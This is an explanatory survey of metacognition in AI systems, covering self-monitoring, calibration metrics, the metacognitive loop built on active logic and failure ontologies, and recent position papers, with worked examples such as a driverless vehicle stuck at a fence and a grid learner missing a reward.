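# Metacognition in AI systems: proposals for self-monitoring, self-evaluation and detecting unfamiliar situations

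## What does it mean for a machine to monitor its own thinking?

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own reasoning, learning or performance. Psychologists coined the word in the 1970s to describe people. A student uses metacognition when she senses that she has not yet learned a page and rereads it. Computer scientists later borrowed the word for machines that do something comparable. A robot may compare its actual movement with the movement expected from its plan, an image classifier may flag a photograph unlike any in its training data, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) may give a percentage for how likely its answer is to be correct.

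Since the 2000s some AI researchers have argued that abilities like these would protect systems from brittleness, their term for failure when conditions differ even slightly from those the designers planned for. Interest revived around 2023, when researchers began applying the idea to language models. Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. Cox and Raja, in the collection *Metareasoning* (MIT Press, 2011), complained that authors used different terms for the same concept and the same term for different ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found similar inconsistency in the newer literature, where "metacognition" often means only that a model revises its own draft.

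### A vehicle and a fence

One entrant in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the American defence research agency first held in 2004, came up against a fence it could not detect and kept trying to drive through it. Anderson and Perlis use the case in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) to explain what they think such machines lack.

In a plausible reconstruction of the vehicle's control cycle, the sensor readings show open ground, the planner outputs "forward", and the motors turn. The readings then show open ground again, and the cycle repeats. The planner responds correctly to its input, so checking its logic would reveal no error. A better sensor would have detected this fence, but Anderson and Perlis point out that the vehicle also held no statement that it was supposed to be making forward progress.

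To notice the trouble, the vehicle needs an expectation, such as how many metres its position should change in the next ten seconds. It must then measure the actual change and compare the two while it drives. A mismatch is an anomaly, which Anderson and Perlis define as a deviation from expected values or outcomes. The check isn't specific to fences and would work equally well for a ditch or a broken axle. Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation just as broadly, as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. However, the check depends on accurate measurement. A vehicle that estimates progress by counting wheel turns won't detect a mismatch when its wheels spin in sand.

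Their other example is a satellite that received a command to turn away from Earth to look at an object, but none to turn back. Once it had turned, no further instruction could reach it. With a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth, the satellite could have recognised the silence as an anomaly. Schmill, Oates and colleagues similarly argue in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008) that human onlookers easily spot a machine's failure because they have explicit expectations about what it should be doing.

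Noticing a problem can help a system even if it can't diagnose the cause. Anderson and Perlis observe that the system can still ask for help, use trial and error, or give up and work on something else. Their procedure for choosing a response is the metacognitive loop.

### Object level, meta level and the ground beneath them

The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition" and in 1979 gave its best-known definition, roughly a person's knowledge of, and thinking about, cognition, including memory, attention and problem-solving. This broad definition covers both beliefs, such as a child's view that she is bad at remembering names, and activities, such as checking whether she has remembered a particular name.

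Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed a structure for self-monitoring that engineers could copy. They split cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a model of the object level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information from the object level and updates its model. In control, the meta level sends instructions that start, continue or stop what the object level is doing. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. By design, the object level has no model of the meta level.

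Nelson and Narens contrast this with a mechanism that only monitors, such as a flight recorder, and with one that acts without feedback, such as a timer that restarts a computer every night whether or not anything is wrong. A system needs both monitoring and control to correct itself.

A system can have both flows and still monitor itself inaccurately. In an experiment Nelson published with a colleague in 1988, college students studied each item until they were sure they would get it completely right on a later test, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. Monitoring triggered control as the scheme describes, since the students stopped studying when they felt they had mastered an item, but they felt this far too early.

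A machine does not have to be conscious to monitor its own thinking in this sense, but it needs an internal signal that tracks success or failure, and something that acts on that signal. When Schmill and colleagues write of an agent's "self-awareness", in quotation marks, they mean that the agent checks its expectations. Nelson and Narens were similarly cautious about introspection in people. They regarded people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes, and studied their reports for distortions as well as valid output.

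Cox and Raja extend the scheme downwards by adding a ground level, which contains the environment and the agent's actions in it. The object level is the reasoning that selects those actions, and the meta level is the reasoning about that reasoning. For the vehicle, the wheels and the fence belong to the ground level, the route planner to the object level, and the progress check to the meta level. Although the progress check uses the vehicle's position, which is a fact about the ground, it belongs to the meta level because it treats that fact as evidence that the driving program is not working, whereas ordinary obstacle avoidance uses such facts to steer. The check may respond by recalibrating a sensor or switching planners.

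Two of Cox and Raja's examples show the two directions of flow, control and monitoring. In the control example, a planner that always has a current best plan must decide whether to act on it or spend more time improving it. In the monitoring example, Meta-AQUA, a program for understanding stories, records its own decisions and searches the record for the cause when one of its explanations fails, though it then uses what it finds to set goals for further learning. In 2011 Cox and Raja judged monitoring to be the less studied side. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, finds nearly the reverse, with many detectors that flag errors but very little work on how a system should allocate its own computing effort.

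### Three jobs under one name

Writers on metacognition often fail to distinguish three tasks that a system can perform separately. Self-monitoring tracks the system's own operation while it runs, for example by checking its progress. Self-evaluation judges how good a particular answer, action or ability is. Recognising an unfamiliar situation means detecting that the current input comes from conditions unlike those in the training data. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution.

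An invented example shows how self-monitoring, self-evaluation and detecting unfamiliar situations differ. Suppose a program trained on X-rays of adults looks for fractures. Given a scan of a six-year-old, it correctly flags the image as unfamiliar and also finds the fracture, which is obvious. Next, given a familiar kind of adult scan with a hairline crack, it reports no fracture with 97% confidence. The program has recognised the unfamiliar case but failed to evaluate its own answer on the familiar one. Then a software update dims every image slightly, and the share of scans in which the program reports a fracture falls from 12% to 2% within a week. A self-monitor that compared this share with its usual level would raise an alarm, even though it could not identify a single wrong answer.

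Each of these jobs can help with another. Schmill and colleagues describe a lifelong desert dweller who suddenly finds himself on a skating rink. He discovers that the situation is new by monitoring himself, because the feedback from his body is wrong for walking. Machine learning sometimes uses the reverse approach, as in a system Shakarian mentions that uses an out-of-distribution detector to find errors. This works to the extent that the unfamiliar inputs are the ones the system gets wrong. As the X-ray program shows, a system can also get unfamiliar inputs right and make errors on familiar ones.

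Even self-evaluation is probably not a single ability, at least in people. Nelson and Narens distinguish confidence in an answer already given from predictions about future performance. They divide the predictions into three kinds: how hard an item will be to learn, whether one will still recall it later, and whether one knows something that one can't currently recall. These predictions do not correlate highly with one another. So if a machine is good at one kind of self-judgment, we can't infer much about the others without testing them.

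### Calibration and discrimination

Self-evaluation scores can be judged on two distinct properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well ranking by score separates failures from successes.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers. System B attaches 95% confidence to each correct answer and 60% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, and its 60% answers are never right, but rechecking every answer below 70% would catch all 20 errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a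 nearly identical pair to argue that expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, favors the wrong model. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It is zero for A and 0.16 for B.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misread a system's confidence score, while a score with zero discrimination doesn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

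Acting on a score requires someone to pick a threshold, and every threshold risks false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of successes that the system flags as failures or, for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the share of familiar inputs that it flags as unfamiliar. Suppose a system scores its doubt about ten answers, eight right and two wrong. Six of the right answers score 5, and the other two score 20 and 30. The wrong answers score 10 and 40. Flagging every answer that scores 10 or above catches both wrong answers but also flags two of the eight right ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. Flagging only those that score 40 or above produces no false alarms but misses one wrong answer.

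AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all possible thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 16 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure that scored 40 beats all eight successes and the failure that scored 10 beats six, so AUROC is 14/16, or about 0.88. A coin toss gives 0.5. System A scores 0.5 and system B scores 1. (Cacioli, like many authors, treats correct answers as the thing to detect. That leaves AUROC unchanged, but a "false alarm" then means a wrong answer with high confidence.)

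AUROC does not account for how rare failures are. If a system fails once in 1,000 tasks, a monitor that catches every failure with a 5% false alarm rate will, over 100,000 tasks, flag 100 failures and 4,995 successes. How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. Shakarian cites a system for turning text into equations in which an alarm prompts a more powerful language model to make the correction. Only 48.8% of the flagged errors were real, yet overall accuracy reached 87.7%. He also cites a theoretical result that even a very accurate error detector may not improve the final answers if the system has nothing better to replace the errors with.

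An average can also hide subjects on which a model does poorly. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 language models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One had a respectable-looking overall AUROC of 0.712, but it scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

### Measurement from outside

Computing any of these figures requires a record of which answers were right, and a system in use seldom has one. External testing, in which people or tools outside the system measure it before or after deployment, can supply that record. An engineer could then use the results to correct system B's scores with one line of code that relabels 60% as 0% and 95% as 100%, provided the pattern holds on new questions. Relabelling can't help system A, because it would change every score in the same way.

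A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and can stop it or hand over control. Engineers may build the monitor separately from the system it checks. Whether its work then counts as self-monitoring depends on whether one considers the monitor part of the system.

Outside measurement can also be wrong. Cacioli's paper compares how informative four language models' confidence is, and its earlier versions reported that the less accurate models had more informative confidence. A comparison with human judgments showed that the automated scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the model that had seemed to have the most informative confidence dropped to third of four. On one of the two question sets, the relation between accuracy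 and informative confidence disappeared.

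## Why did researchers want AI systems to monitor themselves?

Much of the early work on self-monitoring programs aimed to save computing time. Recovery from failure became a central motive in the early 2000s, when a group at the University of Maryland argued that AI systems break because they can't detect when they are failing.

### From rules about rules to self-repairing spacecraft

In 1977 Randall Davis and Bruce Buchanan of Stanford University described "meta-level knowledge", a program's knowledge about its own knowledge. Their program TEIRESIAS helped doctors add rules to MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections by applying hundreds of if-then rules. Some of this knowledge saved time by specifying which rules to try first for a given kind of patient. TEIRESIAS also held summaries of what the existing rules on a topic had in common. When a doctor typed in a rule that lacked a condition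 found in most similar rules, the program pointed out the omission. This was an early example of a program checking something against an expectation, although it checked the doctor's rule and not its own performance.

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each further step of computation as an action that takes time. In their approach, a program should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time spent.

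Michael Cox's programs of the 1990s looked for the causes of their own mistakes. Meta-AQUA, his story-understanding program, started with the belief that dogs bark at things that threaten them. In one story a police dog barks at a suitcase in an airport, and the program inferred that the suitcase threatened the dog. It then read that the dog had detected drugs. Meta-AQUA could then check its record to see whether it had lacked the right knowledge or had failed to retrieve knowledge it already had, two faults that need different remedies. In *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (2005), Cox went further and argued that an agent can't operate continuously and independently unless it is introspective. He said earlier efforts had failed because they didn't fully integrate reasoning, self-monitoring and behaviour.

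Engineers had meanwhile built fault detection and recovery into machines, mostly without calling it metacognition. In the 1990s Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak of NASA's Ames Research Center designed Livingstone, a program that reconfigures a spacecraft after a fault. It has a model of each component and its possible states. A valve, for example, can be open, closed or stuck shut. If the model predicts thrust but the sensors detect none, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component states that would explain the readings, then for the commands that would restore thrust with the fewest resources, perhaps through a different set of valves. It flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999.

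Schmill and colleagues name Williams and Nayak's work as similar to their own. But Livingstone depends on a detailed model of one particular machine, and engineers have to write that model component by component, while the Maryland group hoped for a monitor that they could attach to almost any AI system.

### The argument from brittleness

Anderson and Perlis call brittleness "arguably the single most important problem in AI". Their 2005 essay and the 2008 paper by Schmill and colleagues together make an argument with four premises:

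1. Designers cannot list in advance every perturbation that a system will meet.
2. The failures that perturbations cause nevertheless fall into a few kinds.
3. Strategies for coping with failure are fewer still.
4. Noticing trouble helps even without a diagnosis, because the system can stop, ask for help or try something else.

The researchers conclude that designers should give a system expectations about its own operation and a general-purpose component that responds when an expectation fails. The first and last premises are enough to justify giving each system its own alarms. The claims about failure types and coping strategies are needed to support the more ambitious conclusion that one reusable monitor could serve robots, dialogue programs and learning systems.

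Researchers modelled self-monitoring in AI on human behaviour. Anderson and Perlis cite studies in which students who judged the difficulty of their material more accurately did better academically. They also cite patients with frontal lobe damage, who have trouble adjusting when a word they have learned to apply to big things is now used for small ones. These findings suggest that self-monitoring and coping with change are linked in people. Finding out whether adding a monitor helps a program cope better requires experiments on programs.

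### Can designers list what will go wrong?

The main evidence for the first premise is the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge. All fifteen competing vehicles had qualified by completing a mile-long obstacle course, but on the longer desert course each met a situation it wasn't prepared for. Some broke down mechanically. Others left the route and hit obstacles that their programs couldn't handle, and several got stuck on embankments. Schmill and colleagues blame "defensive design", in which engineers try to list the ways a system might fail and prepare for each.

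Fifteen capable teams missed something in the race, but this doesn't show that the task is hopeless. In the next race, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a desert course of about 130 miles. More engineering and testing can evidently remove many failures, at least on one kind of terrain. Anderson and Perlis also accept that designers can often anticipate a system's problems and build in specific remedies, but they doubt that this will be the most effective strategy in the long run. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that designers can't list every problem in advance, and it applies best to systems that work unsupervised in open-ended surroundings.

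Schmill and colleagues argue that learning alone is not enough to get a system out of trouble, because a learning process also works only in the situations its engineers designed it for. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, by Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, adds that a learner needs guidance on when to learn, what to learn and when to stop. The vehicle that kept driving at an undetected fence was collecting plenty of data, but nothing in its program used that data to trigger learning.

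They list four capacities that a robust system would need. It must know enough about its goals, actions and results to detect when it is not meeting its goals. It must also be able to make targeted changes to itself, check whether each change is working, and do all this in real time.

### Are there only a few ways to fail?

The second and third premises have some intuitive appeal. A blocked corridor, a flat battery and a broken wheel all leave a robot making less progress than it should, and its options are much the same in each case: try again, take another route, recalibrate, retrain, ask someone or give up. Schmill and colleagues say they came to this view while building earlier systems, but their research was meant to test it. Their "primary scientific hypothesis" is that a general classification of failures could serve many different systems.

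But there may be few kinds of failure only because each kind is broad. "Model error", one of the group's categories, covers both an outdated map and a mistaken belief about how wheels behave on ice, which need different repairs. A general diagnosis must eventually lead to a specific action on a specific machine, and the designers of the host system have to declare which actions it can take.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that their classification still had too few links between symptoms, failures and responses for truly general reasoning. They also didn't know whether the links would have similar strengths across domains or whether each system would need its own. If each did, designers would still have to do much of the work that a general monitor was supposed to save. Schmill and colleagues also acknowledge that their running example, a program that learns to collect rewards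 on a grid, was simple. It had so few ways to fail, and so few possible responses, that a programmer could easily have anticipated them all and written the responses in directly.

### Does the problem of listing return?

Designers who stop listing perturbations must still supply expectations, so they may only have exchanged one endless list for another.

The satellite that turned away from Earth supports the Maryland group's argument. Many things could cut a satellite off from its controllers, including a bad command, a jammed antenna or a software crash, but the single expectation of frequent contact covers them all. Spacecraft engineers use the same idea in command-loss timers, which start a recovery routine when no command has arrived for a set time. Anderson and colleagues did something comparable in a tank video game by attaching to the "move" action the expectation that moving would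 not destroy the tank. A violation shows that something is destroying tanks, even if the programmers had not anticipated the cause.

Expectations therefore save work, since one description of normal operation excludes many failures at once. But someone has to choose the right expectations, and Anderson and Perlis list this first among their open research questions. Their work with the reward-collecting program shows how easy it is to choose badly. The time between rewards was extremely informative, but average reward per turn, which seems the natural quantity to watch, was "not a particularly useful metric".

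Another of their examples is an imaginary Mars rover that sorts rocks. It scores over 90% at a desert test site on Earth, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". A rover programmed to expect the usual share of unknowns would detect the change at once. But if the Martian rocks had resembled the wrong categories, the rover would have misclassified them without any rise in unknowns, and this check would have missed the error.

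Schmill and colleagues reply that the designer needn't supply every expectation, because the monitor can learn some from experience. Anderson and Perlis pass on a suggestion from others that deciding what a system should expect in each state will expose faults at the design stage. Both points reduce the burden on the designer. But a system that learns what is normal while a fault is present will learn to treat the fault as normal. Designers also still have to list some expectations, though fewer, and a failure that violates no expectation still goes unnoticed.

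### Does noticing help without a diagnosis?

Stopping or asking for help works when it is safe whatever caused the problem. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can stop. The satellite couldn't ask anyone for help, but turning back towards Earth would have been a sensible response to almost any loss of contact.

Other machines have no response of this kind. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) argues for more metacognition by citing recent AI failures, including a robot taxi that dragged a woman 20 feet in San Francisco. The details of that case also show a limit of the brittleness argument. The Cruise taxi struck the woman in October 2023 after another car had knocked her into its path. It detected the collision and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to get out of traffic, with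 the woman underneath. The system detected a problem and took a standard precaution, but this injured her further because the diagnosis was wrong. In cases like this, the benefit of detecting a problem depends on how the system responds, and choosing a good response may require the diagnosis that the fourth premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does monitoring cost more than it saves?

A monitor uses time and computing power that the main task could have used. Anderson and Perlis reply that their metacognitive loop must stay "simple and fast", without deep reasoning. The monitor also checks itself. If it spends too long on a problem without progress, it treats the delay as an anomaly, and the system must abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. They contrast this with approaches that assume reasoning about reasoning will take little time and have no remedy when that assumption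 fails.

Whether the bargain pays depends on the case. Anderson and Oates (2007), in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, express the field's research question in this conditional form: for which combinations of system, component and environment does monitoring and controlling the component bring benefits, and which benefits? Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the trade-off a formula. Their metacognitive controller chooses how to handle each input, for instance by sending it to a small model or a large one. The designer then tries to minimise

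average of (error + α × running cost) + β × overhead of the controller,

where α and β set how heavily the running cost and the overhead weigh against mistakes. A system that always uses the same model is a special case with no overhead. The controller "pays for itself" if its better choices save more than it costs.

An invented example shows how a controller can either reduce or increase the total computing used. A small model uses 1 unit of computing per question and a large one uses 10. Of 100 questions, the small model can answer 80 correctly and the large model can answer all of them. Sending every question to the large model uses 1,000 units. A controller that uses 1 unit per question and always identifies the 20 hard ones reduces the total to 380: 80 for the easy questions, 200 for the hard ones and 100 for the controller. If 95 of the questions were hard, the same controller would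 raise the total to 1,055. Chuprov and colleagues leave the exact conditions under which a controller saves computing as an open research task, and they note that the signals it relies on can be wrong.

### Can introspection make decisions worse?

Psychologists have evidence that analysing one's own preferences sometimes worsens judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with experts' ratings, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11.

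Schmill and colleagues cite the paper and suggest that the harm may arise only when the object level is already working adequately. Their monitor starts its diagnosis after an expectation fails, which is a sign that something at the object level needs attention. The jam tasters had no such sign. Comparing a sensor reading with a predicted value is also much less intrusive than making up reasons for a preference.

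The reply depends on accurate alarms. When an expectation is too strict or a sensor misreads, the monitor starts diagnosing a system that was working. Schmill and colleagues themselves expect metareasoning to do damage in this case, though they offer no experiment to test it. Even a monitor that helps on average can make some situations worse. Anderson and Perlis report that their more sophisticated monitor performed best overall on the reward-collecting task but underperformed when the changes to the rewards were moderate.

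### The TRAP framework

By the 2020s the systems in question were mostly neural networks, which have no explicit plan or list of beliefs for a monitor to inspect. Wei and colleagues restated the case for such systems after a 2023 workshop sponsored by the US Army Research Office. Their framework, TRAP, stands for transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception, and each heading comes with a failure:

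| Heading | Failure |
|---|---|
| Transparency | A language model falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment |
| Reasoning | The San Francisco taxi dragged a woman |
| Adaptation | A learning program needed retraining after slight changes to its environment |
| Perception | A robot in South Korea mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death |

Wei and colleagues describe an ordinary AI system as a function *f* that turns an input into an output, and metacognition as a second function *g* that can be placed at different points around it. For transparency, *g* explains what *f* did. For reasoning, *g* feeds information about the system back into *f*'s decisions. For adaptation, *g* may lead to a revised version of *f*, or determine that a different function should handle the input. For perception, *g* assesses how reliable the system's sensory processing is before *f* interprets the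 data. This adds to the Maryland work by identifying where self-monitoring can enter a trained network. They also favour neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. These rules can encode knowledge that exposes a network's errors.

Wei and colleagues' position paper relies mostly on argument. It cites some experimental support, including a method that learns rules about when a network makes errors. The method improved on the best previous network for classifying movement data and also helped with out-of-distribution data. The four failures that open the paper are weaker support. Wei and colleagues reason that because major failures persist despite huge industry investment, "pure engineering solutions" are unlikely to be enough. But a metacognitive component is also engineering, and they don't show that one would have prevented any of the four failures.

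### Wise machines

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim. It began as a preprint and appeared in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. The lead author is the psychologist Samuel G. B. Johnson, not Bonnie Johnson, who published a separate proposal on metacognition and AI safety in 2022. His co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell.

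One argument for AI self-monitoring starts from human wisdom, which it defines as skill with problems that exact analysis can't solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may lie far outside experience. People manage with simple strategies such as "trust your own judgment" and "trust the expert". These often conflict, so people also need metacognitive strategies to seek missing information, choose between rules and check that the result isn't absurd. For example, a world-class cardiologist might consult a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history.

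Johnson and colleagues argue that, besides catching breakdowns, metacognition would make AI systems more robust, easier to explain, better at cooperating and safer. In an abstract of the work, they also present wise AI as an alternative to aligning systems with specific human values, a task they consider "fraught with conceptual and practical difficulties".

The evidence Johnson and colleagues cite shows that language models have poor metacognition more clearly than it shows that improving it would help. For instance, the models often invent an answer rather than admit ignorance, and they judge the strength of their own evidence poorly. Johnson and colleagues infer the four benefits of better metacognition from people, and they acknowledge that the comparison might fail. Much human metacognition saves scarce mental resources, which a machine may have more of. People may also construct explanations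 for their actions afterwards, in which case a machine modelled on them could give explanations that are useful but false. A system's confidence is also hard to check on many problems that call for wisdom, because they have no agreed answer.

### Two position papers of 2026

In May 2026, Chuprov and colleagues argued that metacognition should be a general design principle for AI. Their main addition is their attention to computing resources. They answer three objections. The first is that ever-cheaper computing will make careful budgeting pointless, and they reply that reasoning about uncertainty should improve robustness at any scale. The second is that a system could instead generate many answers and select the best, but this multiplies the computation needed and is often too slow for safety-critical work. The third is that modern AI already monitors itself under other names. They partly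 agree, but object that each project uses its own methods with no shared theory.

Chuprov and colleagues also report an experiment in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without revealing their data and a central server combines their contributions. They simulated 20 participants classifying retinal scans, four of whom had deliberately wrong labels on all their data, and compared six rules the server could use to filter out suspicious contributions. Two of the rules failed to exclude all the bad participants in some rounds, and the shared model ended up with more errors. The rule that settled on a good model fastest adjusts its filtering as training proceeds, and it worked best when it excluded contributions more than 2.5 standard deviations out.

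This is evidence that some filters work better than others against a known attack. It is weaker evidence for metacognition as a general principle, because the experimenters chose the attack and then tuned the filter to it, while the brittleness argument is about perturbations that nobody planned for. The server also judges the participants' contributions, so the experiment counts as self-monitoring only if the server and participants are treated as one system.

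*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026), the other paper from that month, contains no experiment. It separates three questions about any self-monitoring scheme: what the system should monitor and why, which procedure does the monitoring, and whether the signal is useful to the people and institutions around the system. Ji and colleagues count a confidence score as metacognition only if something can act on it. They define metacognition by its function to answer the objection that the word treats machines as human. They also deny that it means slow deliberation, since good regulation includes knowing when to stop thinking.

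Ji and colleagues give the example of a bank's software that has refused a loan and can tell the applicant what would change the decision, such as a higher income. The advice may be correct about the software and still be useless, because the applicant has no way to earn more or because the bank may revise its model before she reapplies. They want the system to assess such advice before giving it, and to qualify or withhold it where necessary. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that a system's requests for help or warnings of possible error are of little use unless someone receives them, understands them and can act on them, which the brittleness argument takes for granted.

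## How does the metacognitive loop notice, diagnose and repair a failure?

The metacognitive loop runs alongside a host system, the AI program that does the task. It notes an anomaly, assesses it, guides a response, and checks whether the response works. The Maryland group first built the loop on a logic that accounts for the time reasoning takes. From about 2007 they rebuilt it around linked maps of failure, which later became a probabilistic network.

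### A logic with a clock

In ordinary logic, all the consequences of a set of premises hold at once, however long a computer would need to derive them, and a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Both properties cause problems for a program that must detect, while reasoning, that it is running late or that something has gone wrong.

Anderson and Perlis instead use active logic, in which every inference takes one time step. If the system believes A and "A implies B" at step i, it believes B at step i + 1. A clock rule replaces the belief "it is now step i" with "it is now step i + 1". Most other beliefs carry over to the next step unless they directly contradict one another. If the system holds both P and not-P at step i, another rule adds the belief Contra(i, P, not-P) at step i + 1. The system can then reason about the contradiction as it would about any other fact.

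Their example is a lunch appointment. B is waiting at a restaurant and expects to see A at 12:00, but A is late. B also has a rule that turns an expectation into an assertion when its time arrives. At one inference per minute (a real system would be much faster), B's beliefs change like this:

| Time | What changes |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | B does not see A, and expects to see A at 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The clock reaches the expected time, so the rule applies |
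| 12:01 | The rule produces an instruction to assert "B sees A" |
| 12:02 | "B sees A" joins "B does not see A" among the beliefs |
| 12:03 | The system records a contradiction at 12:02 and stops carrying the two statements forward |

Asserting that B sees A, even when A isn't there, lets a single rule about contradictions detect many kinds of anomaly, including missed deadlines and conflicting reports from two trusted sources. This works only if B's perception reports that A is absent. Otherwise nothing contradicts the assertion, and B goes on believing that A has arrived. Anderson and Perlis therefore suggest that perception should report the absence of things the system is looking for, but not of everything else it can't see.

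A direct contradiction does limited damage, because the system can set both statements aside before deriving much from them. Contradictions that are only implicit in its beliefs may go undetected for a long time. Anderson and Perlis accept this, since no procedure can check the consistency of every set of beliefs in a sufficiently expressive language. They expect an implicit contradiction that causes trouble to surface eventually as a direct one.

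Once the system has recorded an anomaly, the loop compares it with a stored list of anomaly types. B's case matches "missed appointment", so the loop consults the options listed for that type, and B phones A. If nothing matches, the loop falls back on a general option such as asking for help. Some repairs need only a new belief. Others use an outside process, such as the phone call, or retrain part of the system. In the 2005 design, the loop belongs to an oversight module, which can start or stop the training of other modules and create new ones.

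### What the host has to declare

The group's early monitors were hard to reuse. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues describe them as rule-based programs full of knowledge specific to their host systems, with no sharp boundary between monitor and host.

In the 2008 version, Schmill and colleagues separate the two. The designer declares the host's components, actions, sensors and internal state, and the cost of each response the host can carry out. The designer also declares general properties such as "employs reinforcement learning", meaning that the host learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The monitor's options then include responses that only such a learner can use.

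The host also declares expectations about its activities. For example, it might expect a sensor reading to rise at a certain rate or an action to reach its goal before a deadline. These expectations depend on what the host is doing, so a robot that expects its position to change while it drives need not expect this while it recharges.

Schmill and colleagues want the monitor to be general. It should connect to almost any host through a standard interface and have a category for almost any anomaly. These are separate goals, because a monitor might connect to a new robot in an afternoon but offer no useful suggestions, or diagnose the robot's problems well but take months to connect.

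### Three maps of failure

The monitor's general knowledge sits in three ontologies, which are maps of concepts joined by links:

| Step | Ontology | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Indications | Signs that something has disturbed the system | Reward not received |
| Assess | Failures | General ways in which a system can go wrong | Model error |
| Guide | Responses | Ways of coping, from general to specific | Rebuild models |

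Host-specific expectations feed into the indications, and the responses end in actions that the host can carry out. Everything in between is supposed to apply across hosts. The reasoning therefore goes from a particular sensor reading to an abstract kind of failure, and then to a particular repair.

In the 2007 version, activation spread along the links from one concept to the next. By 2008 the group had turned all three ontologies into one Bayesian network. Each variable in such a network has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When the values of some variables become known, standard algorithms recalculate the probabilities of the rest.

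Cox and Perlis explain in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* that every variable in the loop's network is either true or false. An indication is true if the monitor has observed it. A failure is true if it has occurred, which the monitor can't observe and has to infer. A response is true if it will probably repair the failure. The results depend on the numbers in the tables, which the 2008 paper doesn't give.

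### Why diagnosis comes between symptom and remedy

Earlier versions went straight from a violated expectation to a response. The group added the failure layer because one symptom can have several causes, and some causes only become plausible when several symptoms occur together.

Suppose a program that collects rewards on a grid reaches a square where it expects a reward and registers none. Either its reward sensor has broken, or someone has moved the reward and the program's model of the grid is out of date. Based on past experience, an outdated model is four times as likely as a broken sensor (these numbers are invented). Both would explain the missing reward equally well, so the odds stay at four to one, which means an 80% chance that the model is outdated and a 20% chance that the sensor is broken.

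The program then visits the other reward square and registers nothing there either. A broken sensor would always produce this result, while an outdated model would produce it only one time in ten. The odds of an outdated model versus a broken sensor fall to 0.4 to one, and the probability of a broken sensor rises to about 71%.

The best response depends on the diagnosis. If the model is out of date, the program should relearn the grid, but if the sensor has broken, relearning would make things worse, because the program would learn from false readings that no square holds a reward. A rule that triggers relearning whenever a reward is missing can't distinguish between these cases. Designers could write a separate rule for each combination of symptoms, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

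The failure layer also lets different hosts share a diagnosis. In their 2007 paper, Schmill and colleagues trace how the monitor would handle two failures: the loss of the video-game tank, and a contradiction in a program that takes spoken-style commands about trains. Both count as an "unanticipated state change" and point to an error in one of the host's models. The tank program then makes a new plan, while the train program revises its record of what the user wants. These are worked illustrations, so they don't show how many other systems would fit the same categories.

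### The missing reward from start to finish

The group's program learns to collect rewards on an eight-by-eight grid. It uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate, called a Q value, of how much reward each action in each square will eventually bring. Someone has moved a reward, and the program is about to enter the square where it used to be.

The monitor checks three expectations about this move. The learner should receive a reward of a certain size, its horizontal position should decrease by one, and its vertical position should stay the same. Both positions are as expected, so the move succeeded, but the reward doesn't arrive.

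The monitor makes a fresh copy of the three ontologies for this incident. It links the failed expectation to two general features. One is "reward", the type of sensor involved, and the other is "unchanged", because the reading should have changed and didn't. Together these features raise the probability of the indication "reward not received".

**Assess.** This indication is linked to two broad kinds of failure, "sensor failure" and "model error". A failed sensor may report nothing or report false data. A model error may lie in the learner's predictions or in its procedures for acting. Schmill and colleagues single out the predictions, because a missing reward often means the Q values no longer match the world.

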